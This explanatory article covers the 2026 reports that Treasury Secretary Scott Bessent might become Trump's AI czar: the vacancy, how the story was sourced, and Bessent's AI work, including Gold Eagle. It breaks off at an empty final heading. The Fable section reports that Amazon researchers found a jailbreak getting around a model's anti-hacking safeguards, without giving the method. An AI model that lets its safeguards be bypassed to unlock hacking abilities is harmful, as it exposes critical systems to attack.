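# The report that Scott Bessent could become Trump's AI czar

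## The AI czar post and why it was open in September 2026

"AI czar" is the informal title of the White House official who coordinates federal policy on artificial intelligence. The job became vacant in March 2026. On 22 September, the Semafor article *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was emerging as a frontrunner to fill it. President Donald Trump ruled him out three days later. On 4 October, Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

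Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, has been Treasury secretary since January 2025. Neither job has an obvious connection to AI, but by September he was doing a good deal of the administration's work on it, including talks with China. He could look like a natural candidate partly because nobody had been czar for six months and several officials had divided the work among themselves.

### What "czar" means

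American politicians and journalists use "czar" as a nickname for someone the president asks to coordinate work that several departments share. When Barack Obama brought in Ron Klain to coordinate the response to Ebola in 2014, for instance, the press called Klain the Ebola czar. Congress has given a few of these jobs a legal basis (a 1988 statute set up the office that the "drug czar" heads), but no statute creates an AI czar.

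The departments keep their own powers under this arrangement. The commerce secretary still decides on export controls, and the Pentagon still signs its own contracts. A czar who wants either to act differently has to persuade the people in charge or get the president to tell them. The czar's influence comes from the president and lasts as long as other officials believe the czar speaks for him.

Press accounts describe the AI czar's job differently. The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026) describes the czar simply as an artificial intelligence adviser. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) describes the czar as the leader of a group that coordinates the government's dealings with AI. The first person to hold the title was partly an adviser and partly a coordinator.

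### David Sacks, the first AI czar

On 5 December 2024, President-elect Trump announced that the venture capitalist David Sacks would be his "AI and crypto czar". Lai and Lowenkron (2024), in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*, reported that the position was new and that Sacks was a political ally who had raised money for Trump among technology donors, hosted an event at his San Francisco home that June, and was close to the incoming vice president, JD Vance. Trump said that Sacks would "guide policy for the Administration" in both fields.

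At first, the cryptocurrency half of the job was more clearly defined than the AI half. Lai and Lowenkron expected the czar to give the crypto industry a direct line to the White House and to act as a go-between for Trump, Congress and the agencies that deal with digital assets, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. On AI, they said only that Sacks would have a leading role in deciding how the government adopted and regulated the technology.

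Sacks took the job as a special government employee, a temporary federal official who may serve at most 130 days in any 365 and can keep outside work. He did not have to sell his investments or disclose them publicly, but he had to stay out of matters that could affect his own holdings. These terms allowed him to take the job while remaining a partner at his own investment firm, Craft Ventures, but they also limited how long he could do it.

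Others signed the policies that people credit to Sacks. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* lists several that it says he helped drive. Trump revoked a more cautious Biden-era policy on emerging technology in his first week in office. The White House published an AI action plan with more than 90 federal initiatives in July 2025, and Trump signed an order meant to override state AI rules that December. Nandita Bose reported for Reuters that Sacks also presided over a loosening of Biden-era limits on AI chip shipments to China. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this would have happened without him, which is a general difficulty in judging czars.

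### Why Sacks left

The first accounts of Sacks's departure conflict. On 25 March 2026, the White House announced that he would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts, with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Fox Business presented this as an expansion of Sacks's role and quoted a senior adviser to the president as saying, "David will always be his crypto and AI czar".

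Sacks gave a different account the next day. He told Bloomberg Television that his status had allowed him 130 days and that "we've now used up that time" (quoted in PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair*). Bose reported the same day that Sacks was stepping down. An administration official then confirmed to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, that Sacks no longer held the title, so the Fox Business report was wrong on this point.

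Sacks's 130-day appointment lasted about fourteen months because, as Bose explained, the cap counts only days worked. It applies to any period of 365 days, so Sacks could in principle have built up a new allowance and returned. The cap therefore explains why he stopped in March better than why he stayed away. Bose also noted that earlier in March Sacks had said the United States should "declare victory and get out" of its war with Iran, a rare call of that kind from a prominent member of the administration. She did not present it as a reason for his leaving, and Sacks gave no reason other than the day limit.

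Trump had said when he first chose Sacks that Sacks would lead the council, so the move was not entirely new. PYMNTS dates the council's founding to January 2025, although Fox Business wrote that Trump had created it the same week as the move. In March the White House named the first thirteen members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The council makes recommendations but does not coordinate departments, so nobody in particular was now responsible for that part of the czar's work.

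### Six months without a czar

Sacks kept his access to Trump after losing the title. In May Trump was due to sign an executive order inviting AI companies to submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing, up to 90 days before release. The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with such strong hacking abilities that the company had restricted access to it. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) says that Sacks attended official briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it, but then phoned Trump with objections on the day of the planned signing. Elon Musk and Zuckerberg made similar calls, and Trump postponed the order while executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony.

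Kahn also describes disputes among the officials who were still in their jobs. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead in evaluating models, and the intelligence agencies wanted the task for themselves. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly suggested that the government would license AI models somewhat as it approves drugs, and the White House chief of staff rebuked him on social media. A coordinator's job is to settle such disputes, but a czar would not necessarily have saved the order, since one with Sacks's opinions might have stopped it weeks earlier.

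By June the work had spread further. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser from Silicon Valley and an architect of the administration's AI agenda with Sacks, was about to leave too. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* named five people who were running AI policy "for now":

- Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic and led to the withdrawal of its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable.
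- Scott Bessent took the call when Amazon had safety concerns about Anthropic, although the Treasury does not oversee AI testing.
- Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, did not usually handle AI from day to day but helped to reopen contact with Anthropic after Bessent warned her about Mythos and the banks.
- Ryan Baasch, an aide at the National Economic Council, carried on the programme of Sacks and Krishnan, including the push for federal law to override state AI rules.
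- Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, held technical meetings in Washington and thought that the Treasury had become too involved.

Axios's ranking of these people reflected a single moment and should be given limited weight. By Axios's own account, Lutnick had recently been out of favour, and the letter to Anthropic restored his standing within a week. But their roles did overlap. Chris Fall, who worked under Lutnick at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for evaluating AI models, was holding technical meetings in Washington at the same time as Cairncross. Sources told Axios that Cairncross and Bessent were at odds over the response to Anthropic, while a White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together. Wiles was the only one of the five whose position put her above the departments, and AI was a secondary part of her work.

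### The warnings of September and Trump's reply

The vacancy became publicly urgent only in September, under pressure from inside the AI industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at its rival OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), replied that he and many colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. Ma (2026) recounts both statements in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*.

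On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, with more time between major advances so that developers could evaluate each new model properly before releasing it. He also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, permanently. ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would also welcome a slower pace, so that what the models can do would not "get ahead of alignment and monitoring". Ma reports that Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, agreed with Amodei, and that Altman thought the leading companies might soon announce a pact.

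Trump answered that the warnings were a "HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" around AI. Sacks was calmer but reached a similar conclusion. At a Politico conference on 16 September, he said that any discussion of regulating AI should begin with the many laws and agencies that already covered it.

### The announcement of 19 September

Three days later, on a Saturday, Trump posted a long message on his platform Truth Social promising an "AI Force" and a new AI czar. Earle (2026) quotes it most fully in *Trump announces creation of ‘AI Force’*, a New York Post story. Trump began by listing what he regards as Democratic hoaxes, including global warming and his two impeachments, and ended the list with "the decimation, or destruction, of AI". CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* took him to be dismissing the fear that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could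 threaten human existence. His reply to Amodei and Altman the week before supports that reading. But the words themselves seem aimed at least as much at what he saw as a campaign against the industry, and he went on to complain about the "crazed" attacks on data centres, which had become an issue in the midterm elections.

When Trump promised a czar, he also made two commitments that are hard to reconcile. He wrote that his government would not "in any way hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry", which he thought might one day make up a quarter of the American economy. He also wrote that the government would be "looking for BAD", and that the AI Force was for this purpose. Ma saw this as a hint of a law enforcement role. But in the same passage Trump said that the existing criminal and civil justice system could do the job very easily. If so, it is unclear what he wanted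 a new force to add.

Trump compared his proposal to the Space Force, a military branch that Congress established within the Department of Defense in December 2019, during his first term. ABC News pointed out that creating another branch would require a further act of Congress, and Trump did not say he would ask for one. The Super Intelligence Force he eventually set up was instead a task force of existing officials, headed by Clayton.

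When Trump announced the AI Force, he did not assign it to an agency or give it a budget or a leader. He said the czar would arrive in the "near future" but gave no date. Wheatley (2026), in *Trump says he's planning to create an 'AI Force'*, noted that Trump did not explain the czar's duties either, and the White House did not immediately respond to ABC News's request for comment. Ten days later, with the post still vacant and a meeting with AI executives approaching, Gold (2026), in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting*, reported that it was unclear whether filling the post was a priority. The only detail Trump had offered about the candidates, on 19 September, was that he was screening "High I.Q. individuals".

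## What the report said and how Trump answered it

Gold and Talcott published their Semafor article at 1:55 pm on Tuesday, 22 September, three days after Trump promised a new czar. They wrote that Bessent was "emerging as a frontrunner" for the post, citing "three sources familiar with the matter".

### What Semafor reported

The claim was more modest than many later versions. Gold and Talcott called Bessent "a frontrunner" rather than "the frontrunner", which leaves room for someone equally well placed, and "emerging" suggests that he had only recently become one. In that sentence, they did not report an offer or a decision by Trump. Their headline, "Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'", also did not specify who was considering him.

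The description of the sources is vague too. Someone "familiar with the matter" could be a White House aide who had heard Trump discuss the choice, a Treasury official who hoped Bessent would get the job, or a lobbyist who had heard about it from either of them. Reporters often have to be this vague to protect their sources, but they can sometimes be more specific. In December 2025, when Bessent was being discussed for a different White House job, Bloomberg Tax's *Bessent Under Discussion to Also Lead National Economic Council* (2025) attributed the idea to Trump's "aides and allies", so readers knew whose discussions the sources were describing. The word "frontrunner" doesn't tell readers who ranked Bessent ahead of other candidates.

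Gold and Talcott gave two reasons why Bessent was a plausible choice: he had long had "a central role" in the administration's AI policy, and he had just held early talks on AI with China. To support the first, they linked to a Semafor article of 17 June about a disagreement over what the government should do with any shares it might acquire in AI companies. Bessent wanted to use the shares to seed Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Lutnick, the commerce secretary, preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Talks about the idea were at an early stage, and most of the industry disliked it. This falls short of showing a central role, because Bessent was only one of two cabinet members with a plan for one possible policy.

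Another Semafor reporter provided better support later that month. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reported that Bessent had sought a more active role in AI policy earlier in the year. Financial institutions had warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve systems that banks use to send each other money. If he became heavily involved then, "long" meant a period of months.

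These reasons make Bessent a sensible candidate, but the article's only evidence of what Trump was thinking came from its three sources.

### What Reuters added

Reuters published its own story within hours. It cited its own sources, described Bessent as the leading candidate and credited Semafor with the original report, according to *Trump could tap Treasury Secretary Bessent as AI czar* (2026), a summary of the story in the Pakistani newspaper The News International. The Treasury did not immediately respond to questions.

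A Chinese-language summary by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, is more precise about what each Reuters source said. *媒体：美国财政部长贝森特或将出任“AI沙皇”* (2026) ("Media: US Treasury Secretary Bessent may become 'AI czar'") reports that one source said Bessent might get the post and a second said there was no final decision yet. So only one source was behind the part of the Reuters story that supported Semafor. Sputnik's "might" is also weaker than "leading candidate", and it is hard to know from the summaries which is closer to what the source said.

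Even so, the Reuters story does more than repeat Semafor's. Reuters tells readers when it is relying only on another outlet's report. When it passed on Bloomberg's report about Bessent in December 2025, its reporter Palyekar added that Reuters "could not immediately verify the report". In September 2026 Reuters had spoken to a source itself, but that source may have been one of the three people who had already talked to Semafor. Neither outlet named its sources, and reporters following up a rival's story tend to call the same small group of officials. The claim about Bessent therefore had three or four sources.

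Reuters also named two other candidates, as The News International relays:

- Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and had advised Trump on technology for years.
- Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that handles human resources for the federal civil service.

A week later, after Trump had ruled Bessent out, Gold mentioned Kupor as one of the names circulating, though only as an example. She did not mention Kratsios this time.

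Most of the other coverage added no sources, and some of it made the claim stronger. On 23 September the conservative site Townhall published *President Trump Is Reportedly Eyeing This MAGA Favorite for 'AI Czar'* (Bolt, 2026). Its headline named Trump as the person considering Bessent, a detail that was not in Semafor's headline. The article's one-line description, of the kind shown in search results, also dropped the word "reportedly". By the weekend, KSEV Radio's *President Trump Rules Out Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent For AI Czar* referred to "multiple media reports" linking Bessent to the job. That was true, but a reader might think many newsrooms had confirmed the story separately.

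### The White House response

White House spokesman Kush Desai said in a statement to Reuters, as quoted by The News International, that any reporting on personnel decisions the administration had not officially announced "should be regarded as baseless speculation". Desai did not mention Bessent or say that anything in the reports was wrong, though the newspaper introduced his statement as a denial. The statement covers every unannounced appointment, including those that turn out to be real, so on 3 October it would have applied equally to a report that Trump was about to choose Clayton.

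Desai had given almost the same answer before. In November 2025, when Kevin Hassett was reportedly the favourite to chair the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, Desai told Fortune (2025) that until Trump made an announcement, "discussion about Fed nominations is speculation". The September statement looks like a stock reply with "baseless" added, so it is weak evidence against the Semafor article.

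A specific denial would count for more, but the White House also has a poor record on specific denials about Bessent. In June 2025 Bloomberg reported that he was a possible successor to Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair. Free Malaysia Today's *Bessent emerges as possible contender to succeed Fed’s Powell* (2025) records that a White House official dismissed the report as false. Eight weeks later Trump said he had asked Bessent whether he wanted the job. Bessent may have become a candidate only over the summer, but it is at least as likely that the official denied something true.

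### Trump's post of 25 September

Trump answered the reports on Friday, 25 September, the day after his scheduled meeting with Xi Jinping in Washington. He wrote on Truth Social that Bessent would not be his "Super Intelligence (SI) Czar", using the name he prefers for AI. He said that Bessent "doesn't want to" take the role, and that he was doing a great job at the Treasury and "that's where I want to keep him!" The Straits Times carried the post in a Reuters story that didn't identify another candidate, because the White House had not immediately provided details.

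Trump's two reasons suggest different accounts of what had happened. If Bessent did not want the job, presumably someone had raised it with him, or he had made his feelings known after seeing his name in the news. That fits the idea that he was a serious candidate. The second reason and the closing question suggest that Trump found the idea odd and would not have moved him anyway. Both could be true, since Trump may have been willing to consider Bessent, heard that he was reluctant, and then decided that he had never liked the idea much.

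News outlets mostly repeated the first reason. Gold's later article reports Trump saying that Bessent "didn't want the gig", and KSEV Radio's account also gives only that reason. Trump did not write that he had offered Bessent the job, but a reader of either account would think Bessent had turned it down.

He also wrote of "such a change", as though becoming czar would mean leaving the Treasury. The job did not require that, and Trump had often given Bessent more work without taking away what he already had. According to Sputnik's summary of Reuters's background on him, Bessent had led a large part of the overhaul of trade policy, negotiated with Ukraine over critical minerals and temporarily run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In September 2026 he was also acting head of the Internal Revenue Service. The job that Bloomberg described in December 2025, director of the National Economic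 Council, would also have been in addition to his Treasury post. These examples do not show whether he had time for another post.

In the passage that The Straits Times quoted, Trump did not call the reports false or say that he had never considered Bessent. He had been calling warnings about AI a hoax for two weeks, which suggests he would have been willing to call the reports a hoax too. But he had just decided to keep Bessent as Treasury secretary, and he may have had no interest in correcting the press about how he reached that decision.

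### The Federal Reserve comparison

Trump had ended speculation about Bessent in much the same way thirteen months earlier. On 5 August 2025 he told CNBC that Bessent would not succeed Powell as Fed chair: "Well, I love Scott, but he wants to stay where he is." Trump said he had asked Bessent the night before whether he wanted the job, and Bessent had replied, "Nope, I want to stay where I am" (Lichtenberg 2025, *Bessent won't replace Powell as Fed chair, Trump says*). Trump then said he was taking him off the list.

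When Trump took Bessent off his list of candidates, he confirmed the earlier reports that Bessent had been under consideration. Bloomberg had called Bessent a possible candidate, and by Trump's own account he was one, at least by August. The 2025 reporting was therefore not wrong just because Bessent stayed at the Treasury, and the same is true of the 2026 reporting.

The evidence was better in 2025, though. Bessent was helping to run an organised search for a Fed chair, and Trump described a conversation on a particular evening. In late June, Bessent had told CNBC that he had "the best job in Washington", although he also said that he would go wherever the president thought he was best suited. In September 2026 Trump said only that Bessent did not want the job, without explaining how he knew. His account of Bessent's wishes is believable mainly because it matches what Bessent had said the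 year before.

Hassett's case is another reason not to judge such reports by who gets the job. He was the favourite for Fed chair in November 2025, though Fortune cautioned at the time that Trump was known for surprises. Hassett did not become chair. He was still running the National Economic Council in May 2026, when Powell's term ended, so the second job Bloomberg had described for Bessent never opened up. The press had now linked Bessent to three other senior posts in about fifteen months, and he had taken none of them. That is a reason to expect him to stay in his post the next time his name comes up, but it also suggests that the people around Trump keep thinking of him when there is a vacancy.

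### How accurate the report was

The evidence supports a limited version of Semafor's claim. On 22 September, people with some knowledge of the administration's discussions probably thought Bessent was a leading choice for AI czar. It is much less clear that Trump thought so, and there is no good evidence that he offered Bessent the job.

The simplest explanation is that the article was accurate and Trump then decided against Bessent. One Reuters source broadly agreed with Semafor's three, and a second said the decision was still open, as one would expect if Trump decided a few days later. Trump's remark that Bessent did not want the job is also consistent with this explanation. Semafor stood by its account when Gold wrote on 29 September, without qualification, that Bessent had "emerged" as a frontrunner before Trump "shot it down".

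Bessent's failure to get the job is only weak evidence against this explanation. If, to use invented numbers, he had a 40% chance on 22 September and three other people had 20% each, he was the clear frontrunner but still more likely than not to miss out. Showing that the article was wrong would require evidence about the discussions on that day, such as an account from someone involved that Bessent's name had not come up. Neither Desai nor Trump offered such evidence.

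Someone may also have given Semafor the name to help Bessent or to stop him. Officials sometimes leak a possible appointment to see how people react, and opponents can leak one to force the president to reject it early. Bessent had both friends and rivals with a reason to do this. In June a source told Axios that he was "trusted by the private sector and critical infrastructure operators as a sober actor", and another thought him more reasonable than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had openly disdained Anthropic. Lutnick and Cairncross had reportedly disagreed with Bessent over AI.

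But motives like these are common in any administration, and there is no direct evidence that anyone acted on them. Trump's ruling Bessent out doesn't settle the question, since that would be consistent with both a failed attempt to promote him and a successful attempt to block him. If an ally of Bessent's told Semafor that he was a frontrunner, that would be a reason to trust the ranking less, but it could still be accurate.

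The third possibility is that the sources overstated his chances in good faith. The case for this is stronger, because "frontrunner" implies a contest, and there may not have been much of one. Trump had announced the opening only three days earlier, and a week after the Semafor article it was still unclear whether filling it was a priority for him. In such a loose process, an official who hears a colleague say that Bessent would be the natural choice could easily report that he is ahead. Reuters also became more cautious after Trump posted, writing only that "some had seen" Bessent as a frontrunner.

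Trump appointed Clayton only twelve days later, although Clayton was not among the three candidates whom The News International listed from the Reuters story. If Trump had been working from a short list headed by Bessent, one might have expected him to turn next to Kratsios or Kupor. Either the sources did not know whom Trump had in mind, or Trump had not yet thought of Clayton.

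## Bessent's record on AI inside the government

The best domestic argument for making Bessent czar was that he had been doing much of the job since the spring. He began with bank security. By July his work included a new government programme for handling software flaws, and AI executives and White House officials were bringing him problems that had little to do with the Treasury's usual business.

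### The banks' fears about Fedwire

Warnings from banks drew Bessent into AI policy. One of the banks' concerns was Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large and urgent payments. A bank with a master account at one of the regional Federal Reserve Banks can tell the Fed to move money from that account to another institution's, and the money arrives almost at once. The Treasury moves its own funds this way, as do a growing number of companies that are not banks. The banks have warned that these newcomers could expose the system to more risk.

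Fedwire carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures Mueller took from the service. The daily average was 886,695 transfers totaling about $4.6 trillion, or more than $5 million per transfer.

An outage could spread quickly because banks count on money they expect to receive the same day. If one bank can't send $500 million to a second in the morning, the second may be unable to pay a third in the afternoon, even if all three are solvent. A few private payment systems could take some of the traffic, but they lack the capacity for all of it.

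Banks had raised this worry for years before Mythos and had been working with the Treasury and the Fed on other ways to move money in an emergency. Mythos made it more pressing because Anthropic said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The banks were warning about what such a model might make possible, and Mueller describes no actual AI attack on Fedwire.

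### The April meeting about Mythos

On Tuesday, 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, called the heads of the biggest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. Regulators class all of these banks as systemically important, meaning trouble at any one could threaten the wider financial system.

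Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models that other companies might build, and were protecting their systems. Anthropic had published examples of what Mythos could do. None involved a financial institution directly, but in one the model broke into a web browser in a way that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

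Powell's presence mattered because the administration was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which kept its models out of military work. If Bessent had called the banks in alone, they might have seen his warning as another attack on the company. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's participation signalled concern about the whole financial system.

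Bessent's meeting with bank CEOs is one of the better documented parts of his record. Bloomberg and Reuters each relied on anonymous sources, but Kevin Hassett then confirmed the meeting on Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, quotes Hassett as saying it was "appropriate" for Bessent to call the bankers in, and that many of them were in town anyway.

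Bessent acted a few days before his foreign counterparts. The Bank of Canada met that country's major banks on the Friday, and the Bank of England was still planning its own meeting. But their reactions suggest that meeting with banks was what a competent financial official would do about Mythos. The April meeting is therefore better evidence of Bessent's competence as Treasury secretary than of his ability to do a much broader job.

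### Repairing relations with Anthropic

Ten days after the bank meeting, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) treated the meeting as a sign that relations were improving. Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but the order was on hold while the company fought the Pentagon in court. The two sides tried to keep that dispute separate and discuss how the rest of the government might work with Anthropic.

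With access to Mythos, the Treasury could find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic had given access only to a small group of companies, and the Treasury wanted to join them. A source familiar with Bessent's thinking told Axios that Bessent understood Anthropic was a private company but believed "there is a role for government to play here".

It is hard to say how much Bessent contributed to the thaw. His warnings to Wiles about Mythos and the banks probably helped persuade her, but she would probably have come under pressure to talk to Amodei even without Bessent. A Trump adviser said the matter had reached Wiles because "everyone's complaining", and another official said every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models.

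Some officials also thought that Anthropic was manipulating them. One complained that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government" and was succeeding. This official may have had Bessent in mind, among others. The better relations lasted less than two months, until the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June.

### The June executive order

In May, Bessent worked on the executive order that Trump was due to sign on the 21st. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that he had taken on an "outsize role" in writing the policy and had privately expressed alarm at its slow progress, one cause of his dispute with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

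Then Trump called off the signing. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) attributed this mainly to Trump's dislike of regulation. Trump's instincts and Sacks's phone call influenced the decision more than Bessent's work on the text did.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Bessent, Sacks and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had met at the White House the day before, according to a New York Times report that the website longform.social cites. Mueller writes that Bessent had been steering the administration away from a hands-off approach, and in one sense he succeeded, because the order created a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models before release.

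The concessions in the final text mostly went to the other side, though. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks got the review period cut to 30 days and kept the process voluntary when some officials wanted to make it mandatory. It is unclear whether Bessent was one of them. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that worries about Mythos had changed the administration's general approach very little. Bessent may have won the argument for issuing an order but lost much of the argument over what it should require.

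Bessent defended the order at a Senate Finance Committee hearing on 3 June. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told him that a purely voluntary system would put the banks and national security at risk, and called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), Bessent said the only difference was that the deadline for setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws had gone from 90 days to 30. When Warner then asked about rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), Bessent said the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety".

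Bessent's account of the changes is hard to reconcile with the CSIS analysis, which compared the order with a leaked draft. It found that the notable change was to the period of early access to new models, which had also gone from 90 days to 30. Both periods may have changed, or Bessent or FedScoop may have confused them. If FedScoop reported him correctly, he left out the most important concession to the industry.

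For a short time in June, Bessent's Treasury had more responsibility for AI than before, and Lutnick's Commerce Department had less. Section 2(d) of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required the Treasury secretary to form the clearinghouse after consulting the national cyber director, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Section 3 also gave the Treasury a share in designing the review process. Semafor reports that officials told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop similar work while they put the order into effect.

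### Gold Eagle

The White House named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle. It deals with vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker can use to break in. AI tools can now find these flaws faster than programmers can fix them. Several organisations may report the same flaw, some reports will be wrong, and many products may depend on the flawed code without their makers having documented it. When hackers attacked Log4j, a free logging tool, in 2021, government and industry needed months to find and repair the affected software.

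Gold Eagle takes reports of flaws from companies, operators of critical infrastructure (such as banks and utilities) and groups that maintain open-source software. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a platform called VINTS, built with Carnegie Mellon University, that receives outside reports. The clearinghouse then verifies each flaw, and a team of engineers from government and industry decides which to address first and works on the fixes. Officials also planned to search for flaws themselves, using models including Mythos.

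Gold Eagle was already taking in reports when the White House (2026) announced it on 14 July. The announcement came twelve days after the order's deadline, but six weeks from order to announcement is still quick for a new federal programme involving several departments. Distribution was less advanced. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* says that administrators were still creating a way to share the flaws with the organisations that needed to know without leaking them to attackers.

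Gold Eagle can't force anyone to fix vulnerabilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a coordination effort, and notes that the administration had not said who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. CyberScoop and The Record place it under the Treasury. In August, CISA launched a reporting tool for it with the Treasury. According to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), the tool is designed to spot duplicate reports and help with validation. This suggests that CISA does a good deal of the technical work.

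Gold Eagle was running when Bessent's name came up for czar in September, but there was little evidence of how well it was working. The launch announcement gave no figures for flaws received or fixed. A month later, the experts in Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government had promised too much, although they accepted that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

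Companies also have reasons not to take part. A bank that reports a flaw admits that it has one, which could expose it to regulators or lawsuits, according to a lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). The programme's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. If businesses do trust Bessent, they should be more willing to share.

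Gold Eagle depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire in September 2026, and a senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Congress extended the law only until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Industry groups want it to last until 2035.

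People outside the administration wondered why the Treasury had this job. In Lawfare, Frazier called the reason unclear but suggested it might have to do with Bessent's "outsized" role after Mythos. The CSIS analysts thought so too, but noted that much of the government's cyber expertise is in agencies that the order only tells him to consult. When a Republican congressman asked why CISA was not in charge, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, who oversees it, said that criminals mostly use AI for financial gain and that Bessent was "very capable". The first is a fair reason to involve the Treasury, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury should lead on flaws in hospitals or water systems.

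Bessent deserves credit mainly for getting the clearinghouse started, since the idea was not entirely his. A lawyer at the security company HackerOne noted that it resembles a centre for sharing information about AI threats that the White House had recommended in its 2025 AI action plan.

### Amazon's warning about Fable

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent.

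Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including those of other companies. By the following evening, the Commerce Department had put export controls on Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic had taken both offline.

White House officials sent Jassy to Bessent even though Fable's safeguards were not a financial matter in any ordinary sense. This is probably the strongest evidence that Bessent was already acting as a kind of czar. The officials presumably chose him because he had been leading the response to Mythos and they thought he would know what to do.

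Other people decided how to respond, though. Lutnick signed the letter imposing the controls, and Trump put him in charge of them. Senior Anthropic staff were in Washington by that Sunday, and Semafor's sources said they met Cairncross and two Commerce officials the next day. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out, so Bessent's conversation with Jassy was not the only cause of the crackdown. It is unclear what Bessent advised.

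Bessent also could not have judged alone how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic said that it was narrow and that people could get the same results from other models already on the market. Officials thought it unlocked dangerous abilities, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that they spent hours on the Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Judging who was right required testing Fable against its competitors, and the Treasury was not an obvious place to find someone who could do that.

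### Shares in AI companies

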